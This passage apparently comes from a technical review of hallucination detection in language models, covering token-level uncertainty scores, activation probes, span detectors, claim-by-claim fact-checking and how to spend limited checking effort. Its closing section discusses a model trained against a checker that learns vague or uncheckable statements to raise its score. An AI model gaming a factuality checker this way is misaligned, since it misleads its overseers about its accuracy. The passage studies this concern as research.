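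This does not mean that models put more false facts in the background, because the researchers did not check whether the presuppositions were true, and the sample is small. They also told GPT-4 to imitate a politician at a rally and gave it the opening lines of a real speech, so the prompt called for persuasive writing. A biography of Kovel would probably contain fewer slanted presuppositions and more names, dates and side remarks.

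Researchers could get the missing count from existing labels by negating each false sentence and recording whether it still implies the false detail. The negated Kovel sentence would still imply an invented observatory or teacher, but not a wrong year. Researchers would then have to separate presuppositions from side remarks by hand, since both survive negation.

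## Can software spot the risky words as they are written?

Readers overlook many wrong details, so it would help if software could mark a doubtful name or year while the model is still writing. Some detectors use next-token probabilities, which take the least extra computation because the model already produces them. Others use the model's internal state or check the finished answer against a source.

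Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fabricated item higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Five uncertainty scores

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores on the ChatGPT biographies in HalluEntity. They ran the text through 17 other models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each token, so the scores measure those models' uncertainty, not ChatGPT's. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns use the threshold that gave each score its best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

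| Score | What raises it | AUROC | False units caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The token was improbable | 0.57 | 74% | 18% |
| Entropy | Many tokens were possible | 0.57 | 86% | 17% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Likely alternatives would contradict the token | 0.57 | 100% | 15% |
| SAR | The token was improbable, and removing it changes the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 51% | 26% |
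| Focus | The token is a doubtful keyword, or follows doubtful ones | 0.78 | 66% | 38% |

Since 15% of the units are false, a program that flagged every unit would be right 15% of the time, and claim-conditioned probability did no better. In 1,000 units, 150 of them false, entropy would flag about 760 and catch 129 of the errors, while Focus would flag about 260 and catch 99.

Focus works in three steps:

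1. Give a score of zero to any word that is not a keyword. The program spaCy picks the keywords by part of speech and entity type.
2. For a keyword, take the negative logarithm of its probability and add 2 raised to the power of the entropy. Both use probabilities adjusted to give rare words more weight.
3. Add 0.9 times the average score of the earlier tokens, weighted by attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes this one.

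Without the adjustment for rare words, the second step gives the year in the Kovel sentence a score of about 2.1 + 8 = 10.1 if eight years are equally likely, and 0 + 1 = 1 if the model is certain of the year. If the model was unsure about the observatory, so that the earlier tokens have a weighted average score of 6, the third step adds 5.4 in both cases, and even the year that looks certain scores 6.4.

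The third step helps catch errors that follow from earlier ones. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, plain probability gave low risk scores to "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", while Focus detected errors at the end of the sentence by linking them to the earlier phrase "Ukrainian club". But the third step also raises the scores of correct words that follow doubtful ones, and Focus gave more false alarms later in the sentence. It also flagged names such as "American" and "A Bronx Tale" where they were correct.

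Using a larger model to read the text rarely improved AUROC by more than 0.01, although it added 0.12 for Focus with one pair of Gemma models. All the scores did badly on the biographies with the fewest errors, where the best F1 was around 0.2. This suggests they would also do badly on text from current models, which are likely to make fewer errors than ChatGPT did in 2023.

### Uncertainty comes early, errors come late

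Yeh and colleagues found that using plain probability to detect errors also flags too many correct words near the start of a sentence and misses more errors towards the end, where errors are most common.

They attribute this to models becoming overconfident as a sentence goes on. Part of the reason is probably that a sentence can open in many ways, and each further word narrows the choice. The next sentence about Kovel might begin with "She", "In 1935" or "After", so whichever word the model writes will have a fairly low probability, even though none of them is false.

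Similarly, Snel and Oh found that within a single error, entropy helps detect the first token of the wrong span, with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but not the later tokens. Across about 6,900 wrong spans, none of the other signals they tried did much better than chance on the later tokens either. This held for both the first error in a response and later errors.

The later tokens get high probabilities because the model computes each probability given everything it has already written, including the mistake. Suppose that a model gives about equal probability to Trieste, Ljubljana, Zagreb and Graz as the city where Kovel trained. If it writes "Lj", the next token will almost certainly be "ubljana", because hardly anything else starts that way. That high probability reflects how Ljubljana is spelled and is not evidence that Kovel trained there. The uncertainty was at the commitment step, where the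 model chose among the cities.

Averaging token scores across a span can therefore hide an error. If the first of five tokens has an entropy of 3 bits and the others have 0.1 each, the average is only 0.68 bits. Yeh and colleagues averaged the tokens in each unit, which may be one reason entropy did so badly in their test.

The first-token result also has limits. The signal varied a lot between responses, and the errors were departures from a supplied document. Snel and Oh also compared the first tokens of errors with correct tokens of every kind, not with the first tokens of correct names and dates. A model also has to choose among options when it starts a correct name, so some of the 0.8 may come from detecting where a detail begins, whether or not it is false.

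### Reading the model's internal state

Before a model produces its probabilities, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, called activations. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors to read them:

1. They had five open models write long, detailed answers.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities by web search. The researchers counted an entity as fabricated if Claude found it to be wrong or could not verify it.
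3. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at one late layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity.

The labels cover whole spans, but the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe trained to flag every token in the span would learn to flag "born" as well. So the researchers added a second training goal that uses only the highest-scoring token in each span. It requires at least one high score in a fabricated span and only low scores in a correct one. Training began with the token-by-token goal and gradually shifted to the second.

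They also tested probes with adapters, small sets of extra weights that they trained inside the model along with the probe. The table compares both kinds of probe with uncertainty scores for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | AUROC | Fabricated entities caught, with false alarms on 10% of correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
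| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. The software stops just before an entity, has the model write ten continuations, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. "Saint Basil's" and "St Basil's" would count as one answer. This method needs ten extra continuations for each entity, while a linear probe adds almost no computation and can flag a token as soon as the model writes it.

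Adapters can damage the model's writing. When the researchers trained them on Llama 3.1 8B without constraints, an automatic judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Penalising changes to the model's output raised this to 53%, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.89.

When fabrications are rare, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong. Suppose it catches about 70% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of correct entities. If 200 of 1,000 entities are fabricated, it catches 140 and wrongly flags 80, so 64% of its flags are right. If only 50 are fabricated, it catches 35 and wrongly flags 95, so 27% are right.

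The labels have errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In the test with planted errors, Claude missed about one in five and flagged some correct entities. The AUROC changed by only about 0.01 when the larger Claude Opus 4 labelled the test answers, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be fabrications that the labelling missed, and some of its apparent successes may be true details that a web search could not confirm.

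Asking the model works less well. When the researchers asked Llama models whether a sentence from their own long answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68. The activations hold more information about errors than the models used to answer that question.

### Stopping a doubtful answer

A probe that works during writing can also interrupt it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. If any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". For Llama 3.3 70B, the reported rates imply these results per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.5:

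| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21 | 10 |
| Wrong | 55 | 9 |
| Not answered | 24 | 81 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Correct answers made up 50% of those that remained, up from 28% before. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too great for practical use, since people expect a model to be helpful as well as accurate.

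Whether it is too high depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, the model's total rises from −34 to about zero, which is no better than never answering. If a wrong answer loses three points, the total rises from −143 to about −19, a big improvement but still worse than never answering.

If software withheld a whole biography because of one doubtful year, the reader would lose more than if it withheld a short answer. The software could instead mark the year or leave it out, but the experiment tested only short answers.

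### Detectors that use grammar

If fabrications favour certain roles in a sentence, a detector could start by identifying those roles. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, did this for the Mu-SHROOM competition using semantic role labelling, which splits a sentence into verbs, participants and circumstances. One Mu-SHROOM question asks what the Dutch swimmer Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The model answered that she won silver "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". The detector

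1. labels that phrase as a circumstance,
2. asks GPT-4 for background on the question,
3. uses a second model to estimate how likely it is that the background supports the phrase (1.1%), and
4. combines this with the original model's confidence in the phrase's tokens (11%).

The combined score is 0.051. The detector flags anything below 0.5, so it marks the whole phrase.

The competition scored the detector by dividing the number of characters that both it and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. The detector scored 0.358 in English. In Arabic it scored 0.205 with one grammar tool and 0.28 with another, so the quality of the grammatical analysis affects the score. The system in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, which used part-of-speech tags, scored 0.52 in English and came 8th of 44.

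Marking whole roles probably lowers the detector's score. If the annotators marked only "2008" and "Beijing, China", only 18 of the detector's 45 marked characters would match theirs, and it would score 0.40 despite finding the error. The background could also contain fabrications, because it comes from GPT-4. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir report that GPT-4 confirmed 83% of the flagged spans, but this check is not independent because GPT-4 also supplied the background.

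Neither test compares the same detector with and without its grammatical information, so these results don't show whether grammar helps detection, or by how much.

### Newer detectors for finished answers

Several newer detectors learn from labelled spans without explicitly analysing grammar. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports that 27 teams made 623 submissions to the 2026 competition for models that handle both images and text, and that several teams fine-tuned existing models to mark false spans.

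In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) extended span detection to code and to the output of software tools, such as test results and search listings. They took correct answers, had a language model propose small changes and recorded which characters had changed. In one example, the only false part of a line of code is the invented function name `set_active_device`. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to find such spans, given the request, the source material and the finished answer.

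| Material | F1 | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software project descriptions | 0.87 | Inserted |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | Inserted |
| Research papers | 0.75 | Inserted |
| Tool output | 0.72 | Inserted |
| Code | 0.60 | Inserted |
| RAGTruth | 0.57 | Made by models |

The overall F1, which also includes the multilingual dataset PsiloQA, was 0.689. The detector scored lowest on RAGTruth, where people marked errors that models had actually made. Real errors may be harder to recognise, and people also disagree about where they end, whereas inserted errors have exact boundaries. The high scores on inserted errors therefore probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

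Much larger models did worse on code when they had no special training. The best of them scored an F1 of 0.22. It found 59% of the false text, but only 13% of what it flagged was false. In most cases, these models flagged correct new code because it was not in the existing files. A programmer who asks for a repair wants new code, so a detector that treats everything new as unsupported is of little use. The same would apply to a biography, since nearly everything a reader wants to learn about Kovel is new, and most of it may be true.

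Even the trained detector had trouble with changes that put a real name in the wrong place, such as the wrong field of a database record. These changes resemble relational errors in prose, which combine real things into a false statement.

Mathematical solutions contain few names and dates to flag. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trained detectors for them using errors that four larger models had marked. On a standard set of 500 problems, its smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.64 on wrong solutions, up from 0.10 before training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times as large, scored 0.55. But the small detector flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, or about 20 in a 400-token solution. The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 1.3%.

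Rare errors are difficult for other methods too. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) describes a detector that uses patterns of attention, including how much each token receives from later tokens, so the detector cannot judge a token the moment the model writes it. It did better than a fine-tuned Llama model on summaries, with an F1 of 0.45 compared with 0.42, but worse on question answering, where it flagged too many tokens. Both methods scored zero on summaries with the smallest share of fabricated tokens.

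### Does a detector recognise falsehood or only risk?

A detector can score fairly well without recognising any false facts, because some kinds of words are wrong more often than others. In HalluEntity, nouns, names, numbers and adjectives make up 47% of the words but 69% of the wrong ones. A program that flagged all of them would catch 69% of the wrong words and also flag 41% of the correct ones, for an AUROC of about 0.64.

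Ranking words only by position would give a similar result, an AUROC of about 0.67 for an 18-word sentence with HalluEntity's error rates for the start, middle and end. Software could not do this while the model was writing, though, because the last six words can be identified only once the sentence is complete.

Both figures are higher than the 0.57 for plain probability and entropy, though the comparison is rough because Yeh and colleagues scored units instead of single words. An AUROC in the 0.60s is still weak evidence that a detector can tell true details from false ones. Focus applies a version of the first rule by considering only keywords. Its many false alarms on correct names suggest that this rule accounts for a good part of its advantage.

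A better test compares true and false entities of the same type. A detector that had learned only that dates are risky would score 0.5 among dates. Obeso and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each type with at least 200 examples in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and found that the probes performed about equally well on all of them. Entity type alone is therefore unlikely to explain the overall scores on these answers, 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.90 with adapters, and the probes must have learned something that separates true dates from false ones.

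The probe may be detecting how obscure a detail is. Many sources give the year of the first Moon landing, but few would give the year that Kovel joined an observatory. A probe could do well among dates by flagging the obscure ones, especially since the labels treat a detail as fabricated if Claude could not verify it. The researchers did not compare true and false entities that were equally obscure, or that came at the same point in the sentence.

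The probes also worked on text by other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for the model's own text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general features of factuality. This would let an open model monitor a closed one, but it also shows that a probe can do well without access to the writing model's uncertainty. The probe may respond to how obscure a fact is, or to whether the model reading the text knows it. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the second explanation. All the probes did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because it contained true facts that the reading model didn't know. A small monitor may therefore be least reliable on text by the strongest models.

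Two of the best results in the same study have similar problems. For one of them, the probe with adapters reached 0.98 on short trivia questions for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The probe could therefore score well by recognising questions that the model cannot answer, without detecting anything wrong in the answer itself.

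The probes also detected wrong solutions to mathematical problems, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88, although their training labels covered only entities. This suggests that they learned more than which kinds of entity are risky. However, each solution's score was that of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, as wrong answers did in *The Illusion of Progress*, length could explain some of the result.

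Researchers could remove most of these alternatives by using questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. They would ask the model 20 times when Kovel joined the observatory, require the same sentence form each time, and compare the detector's scores for the correct year, 1931, with its scores for the wrong years. The person, the type of detail, its position and its obscurity would all be the same. If the wrong years scored higher, the detector would be responding to the error itself. If all the years scored about the same, it would be detecting only that the model is unreliable about Kovel. Readers could then use the score to decide whether to check the year, but not to tell whether the year is wrong.

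## How should a limited amount of fact-checking be spent?

A detector's score can show which details look doubtful, but a person or program still has to look them up. The simplest policy is to look up everything, so any selective method has to be compared with full checking on accuracy and the amount of work required.

### Checking every claim

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, describe three steps that most programs follow when they check a whole answer:

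1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

FActScore introduced this approach for biographies in 2023, and SAFE extended it to other subjects in 2024 by searching Google. According to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), SAFE can take 13 calls to a model or search engine to check a single claim: two to reword the claim and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that long answers usually contain hundreds of claims, and reduces the number of searches by searching the web only for claims that fail a first check.

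VeriScore, another 2024 method, skips opinions, advice and other statements that nobody can verify. It still needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds for an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead, and one small model then extracts and judges all the claims together. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, although the average times they give (104 and 23 seconds) imply a factor of about 4.5. But VeriFastScore reached the same verdict as VeriScore on only 66% of claims, reached a different one on 18% and missed 15%.

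Zheng and colleagues compared these methods with their own, EAVer. The last column shows how often each method accepted a claim that human annotators had marked as unsupported.

| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |

More searching did not improve the verdicts, and even the best methods accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Checking every claim therefore still misses some errors.

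Money is often not the main constraint. The automatic verifier in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about two cents for an answer with 23 claims. But it is right only 77% of the time. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, and 10 of 100 claims are false, it would catch about 8 false claims and wrongly flag about 21 true ones. Somebody would then have to review 29 flags to find 8 errors.

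Unnecessary checks can also do harm. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, where checking can make the model replace a right answer with a wrong one. Checking only 3% of the answers gave an accuracy about one point higher than checking all of them, but letting the model write a longer answer initially worked just as well as selective checking.

### How many checks does it take to find an error?

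Selective checking is most useful when a person has to read the evidence. If that person checks one word at a time and always judges correctly, the average number of checks needed to find one wrong word is 1 divided by the error rate. At the error rates Yeh and colleagues found in HalluEntity, this is about 2.8 checks among numbers, 3.0 among common nouns, 3.2 among proper nouns, 3.5 among adjectives and 8.5 among prepositions.

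The table compares three policies for 1,000 words of biography. The row for sentence endings assumes every sentence has 19 words, like the Kovel sentence.

| Policy | Words checked | Wrong words found | Checks per wrong word | Share of all wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers only | 227 | 72 | 3.1 | 33% |
| All content words | 473 | 152 | 3.1 | 69% |
| Last six words of each sentence | 316 | 114 | 2.8 | about half |
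| Every word | 1,000 | 221 | 4.5 | 100% |

Checking only names and numbers finds no more wrong words per check than checking all content words. It takes less work only because it covers fewer words, and it leaves two-thirds of the wrong words unchecked. Someone with time for 227 checks would do equally well by picking content words at random.

Checking sentence endings is slightly more efficient, but it would reach only about 30% of the errors if every sentence had 30 words. Combining the policies, by checking only the content words at the ends of sentences, might work better. In the Kovel sentence, four of the last six words are content words ("1931", "412", "variable" and "stars"). If that proportion were typical and all the errors at the ends of sentences fell on content words, 54% of those content words would be wrong, and finding an error would take fewer than two checks on average.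 This is a best case, and the actual rate can't be calculated because Yeh and colleagues do not report error rates for word class and position together.

These figures describe GPT-3.5, and the labelling rules favour content words. The figures also apply only if every check is correct. If the checker accepted 36% of false details, as the best methods above did, finding a wrong number would take 4.3 checks instead of 2.8. Current models probably make fewer errors, so finding one would take more checks. If every error rate were a tenth as high, it would take 28 perfect checks to find a wrong number and 85 to find a wrong preposition, so numbers would still be the better choice.

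When errors are rare, a partial check that finds nothing is weak evidence that a text is reliable. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) argues that the number of checks should grow with the number of claims, or that the text should be shorter. If 2 of 100 claims are false and someone checks 20 at random, the chance of missing both errors is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or 64%. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require 78 checks. Starting with the riskiest claims reduces this number only if the errors are in those claims.

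### One search can settle several details

Counting risky words overstates the amount of checking needed, because one search often settles several of them. A page that gives the year Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory will probably also confirm whether she joined it at all. Risky words are therefore more useful for choosing which claims to check than as separate items to check. If "1931" leads a checker to a claim, the checker should compare the whole claim with the evidence.

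This policy saves little checking in the Kovel sentence. Four of the six claims contain a name or number other than her own name. The remaining two are that she trained under a clockmaker and that she catalogued variable stars, and an obituary that settled the first four would probably settle these too.

Results from the Mu-SHROOM competition suggest that a single search on the question can help about as much as searches on the claims in the answer. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* compared three ways of finding false spans in the English answers. The overlap with the annotators' marks was 0.44 without a search, 0.56 after a search on the question alone, and 0.55 after searches on the claims. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, searched on key phrases from the question and reached an average overlap of 0.53 across 14 languages. These were answers to single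 questions, so one search might cover less of a long biography.

EAVer applies the same idea to long answers:

1. The model lists the claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same person or thing.
2. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them without searching.
3. Otherwise, it makes one focused search for the group and writes a short note of the evidence, which it can reuse for other claims.

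When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer. Accuracy fell slightly, so the extra searches were not improving the results.

The checker itself failed most often on medium-confidence claims, not low-confidence ones. EAVer judged 67% of medium-confidence claims correctly, compared with 80% of low-confidence claims and 85% of high-confidence ones. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make precise search terms. A medium-confidence claim can be about something familiar, such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein won the 1921 prize but received it in 1922, so many pages mention both years and the model can easily pick the wrong one. Perhaps a person, rather than a program, should review medium-confidence claims.

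### Does sentence structure help to choose?

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence's structure to decide how thoroughly to check it. The program links the entities that the sentence connects, such as Kovel to the observatory and the observatory to 1931. If the links form a long chain or fall into separate groups, the program checks each link, searches again for evidence on any that remain unsettled, and then judges the sentence. It checks simpler sentences as a whole.

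In a test in which the program treated all sentences alike, the second, narrower search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results from the first search lowered the share to 11%. When fact-checking is limited, a second search therefore seems more useful than more results from the first.

Choosing sentences by structure reduced the share that went through the second search from 59% to 21% without reducing balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences. But most of this saving may not depend on structure. When Wang and colleagues gave several selection rules the same budget for detailed checking, their rule beat random selection by less than one percentage point, and selecting by sentence length or number of entities did almost as well. Grammar may help to locate an error within a sentence, but this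 test gives little reason to use it to choose which sentences to check.

### Checking while the model is still writing

A check during writing can stop an error before later sentences build on it. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, developed an early version with GPT-3.5. After each sentence, the software

1. asks the model to list the key phrases,
2. gives each phrase the probability of its least probable token,
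3. turns each doubtful phrase into a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?",
4. searches the web and has the model answer the question, and
5. has the model correct the sentence if the answer is no.

The lowest token probability in a name still shows that the model was unsure of the first token, which an average can hide. The method reduced the error rate from 47.5% to 14.5% in articles on 150 topics. It detected 88% of the wrong phrases and corrected 57.6% of the faulty sentences it detected. But the 88% comes from a test in which the software checked every key phrase, including those the model was sure of, so it doesn't show how well the selective version detects errors.

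*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a related method called FLARE. The model drafts the next sentence, and if any token falls below a set probability, the software runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence. The search query leaves out the doubtful words, because searching for a wrong university could bring up pages about that university. On questions that require combining facts from two articles, FLARE answered 51.0% correctly, compared with 39.4% after a single search at the start and 28.2% without searching.

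FLARE usually worked well when 40% to 80% of sentences triggered a search, so it still searches often. Gains levelled off above 60% on one test, and accuracy fell above 50% on another. FLARE also brought no significant gain on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need long explanations. One reason searching can hurt is that irrelevant or conflicting evidence adds uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

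Later methods mainly change what triggers the search. DRAGIN (2024) combines entropy with attention, but this does not reliably help. In tests reported in *QuCo-RAG* (2025), DRAGIN scored slightly higher than FLARE on one set of questions with the largest model and much lower on another (17.7 against 28.3). *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple measures of uncertainty often did as well as complex ones. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) accordingly uses only the token probabilities of a draft answer.

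These triggers all fail when a model is confident but wrong, which seems to happen more often after instruction tuning. QuCo-RAG therefore uses statistics from the training text instead of the model's own confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model either to state its confidence after answering or to write a marker when it becomes unsure. Both versions outperformed FLARE and DRAGIN while searching far less often. When token probabilities are unavailable, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues instead test whether the model is consistent about key facts (*Consistency Is the Key*).

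### References and numbers that a program can look up

A program can check some details without a search engine or a model's judgement. It can look up a DOI in an index and compare the title, authors, year and journal listed there with those in the reference. This catches invented references that carry another paper's DOI. The lookup takes little enough effort to run on every reference, which leaves people free to read the sources and check whether they support the text.

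Numbers can be checked in the same way if they come from a database. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* (2025) proposes that the model attach each number to a specific record. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with the record under a stated rule, such as an exact match or correct rounding, and marks the number as verified only if it passes. A number with no record stays unmarked. Because the display program adds the mark, the model cannot mark an invented number as verified itself.

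If an archive's database gave Kovel's total as 412, the program could confirm the number without a search. But it would miss the error if the model had wrongly written "412 comets", and it would accept 412 even if the archive had miscounted. Most numbers in ordinary prose also aren't recorded in any such database.

### Writing less specifically

A model can state a doubtful detail less precisely instead of checking it. In the earlier example, the right year is equally likely to be any of the eight from 1929 to 1936. "In 1931" has a one in eight chance of being true, "in the early 1930s" has an even chance if it means 1930 to 1933, and "between 1929 and 1936" is certain to be true.

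The difficulty is knowing how vague to be, since a model's probabilities may be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the level with a statistical method called conformal prediction. A simple version works by deleting claims:

1. Have a model answer 99 questions, and have people check every claim in the answers.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
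3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
5. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below this cut-off.

A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, because the cut-off it would need is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the sorted cut-offs, and the chosen cut-off is high enough in 90 of them. The same reasoning applies to rewording, as long as each vaguer version follows logically from the more exact one. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% with most of the original text kept.

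The guarantee requires the new questions to resemble the 99 test questions and the human labels to be right. The confidence scores need not be accurate, although poor scores force the method to delete more. The guarantee is also an average. If three-quarters of users asked about famous people and got answers that were always right, the answers about obscure people such as Kovel could be right only 60% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that answers are useful, since an empty answer contains no false claims.

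### What selective checking can miss

Checking risky words one at a time misses errors in how facts are related, such as a false "because" between two true facts. Checking the whole sentence partly solves this. Wang and colleagues consider the full sentence and check causal links among other connections, but they acknowledge that their method only partly handles causes that extend across several sentences.

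Presupposed details are easier to include in the check if the software writes them out as claims. For example, it should extract "Kovel left Trieste" from "After she left Trieste, Kovel studied astronomy". A checker should also examine what the user's question takes for granted, since a search for why Kovel left Lisbon may not reveal that she never did. These additions make the list of claims longer and offset some of the time saved.

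The most likely error may also not be the most harmful. Suppose that 30% of the years in a medical summary are wrong and only 2% of the drug doses, but that a wrong year does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 100. Checking a dose then prevents 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm on average, compared with 0.3 for a year. A sensible way to rank checks is to multiply the chance of an error by its harm and by the chance that the reader would miss it, then divide by the effort the check takes. Word classes help to estimate only the chance of an error.

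### Can errors move to where nobody checks?

If developers train a model to avoid errors that a checker can find, the model may learn to make statements that the checker cannot fault. A model that scores well by having a high share of supported claims could write one safe sentence and stop. The score used for VeriScore and VeriFastScore therefore also rewards the number of claims, up to a typical number for the kind of question. Suppose that this number is 20:

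| Answer | Share supported | Credit for number of claims | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 exact claims, 15 supported | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 exact claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 20 vague claims, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score penalises short answers but not vague ones, because "in the 1930s" counts as a claim just as "in 1931" does. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a separate helpfulness score to detect answers that are correct but irrelevant. This second score might also penalise vagueness, depending on the judge.

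A checker can also miss errors by discarding the claims that contain them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an argument that SAFE's relevance step removes many verifiable claims. Training a model with SAFE would not penalize errors in those claims.

The number of errors confirmed in medical notes can depend heavily on how strict the checker is. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI systems and put suspected errors to a strict verification panel. The panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions and 5.2% of passages suspected of being under the wrong heading. In a sample of the suspected heading errors, a more lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%, compared with the panel's 4.3%. If developers penalised a model only for errors that such a panel confirmed, the penalties would do little to reduce omissions.

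Some evidence suggests that when software corrects errors during writing, they don't simply move elsewhere. In tests by Varshney and colleagues, errors became less common in every category they counted, including dates, numbers and statements unrelated to the topic. However, they had no separate category for false links between facts, and one correction did move an error. The model had described "Harry S. Kennedy" as the 35th US president, and the correction changed the name to John F. Kennedy. The sentence became true but no longer described the person the user had asked about.

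That experiment corrected a model's text without changing the model. No published study appears to have trained a model against errors in names and numbers and then counted all its other errors by hand. Under the scoring rules, displacement could raise a model's score, but the rules don't show how often it happens. So if a model gets fewer names and numbers wrong after such training, that is weak evidence that its answers are more accurate overall.
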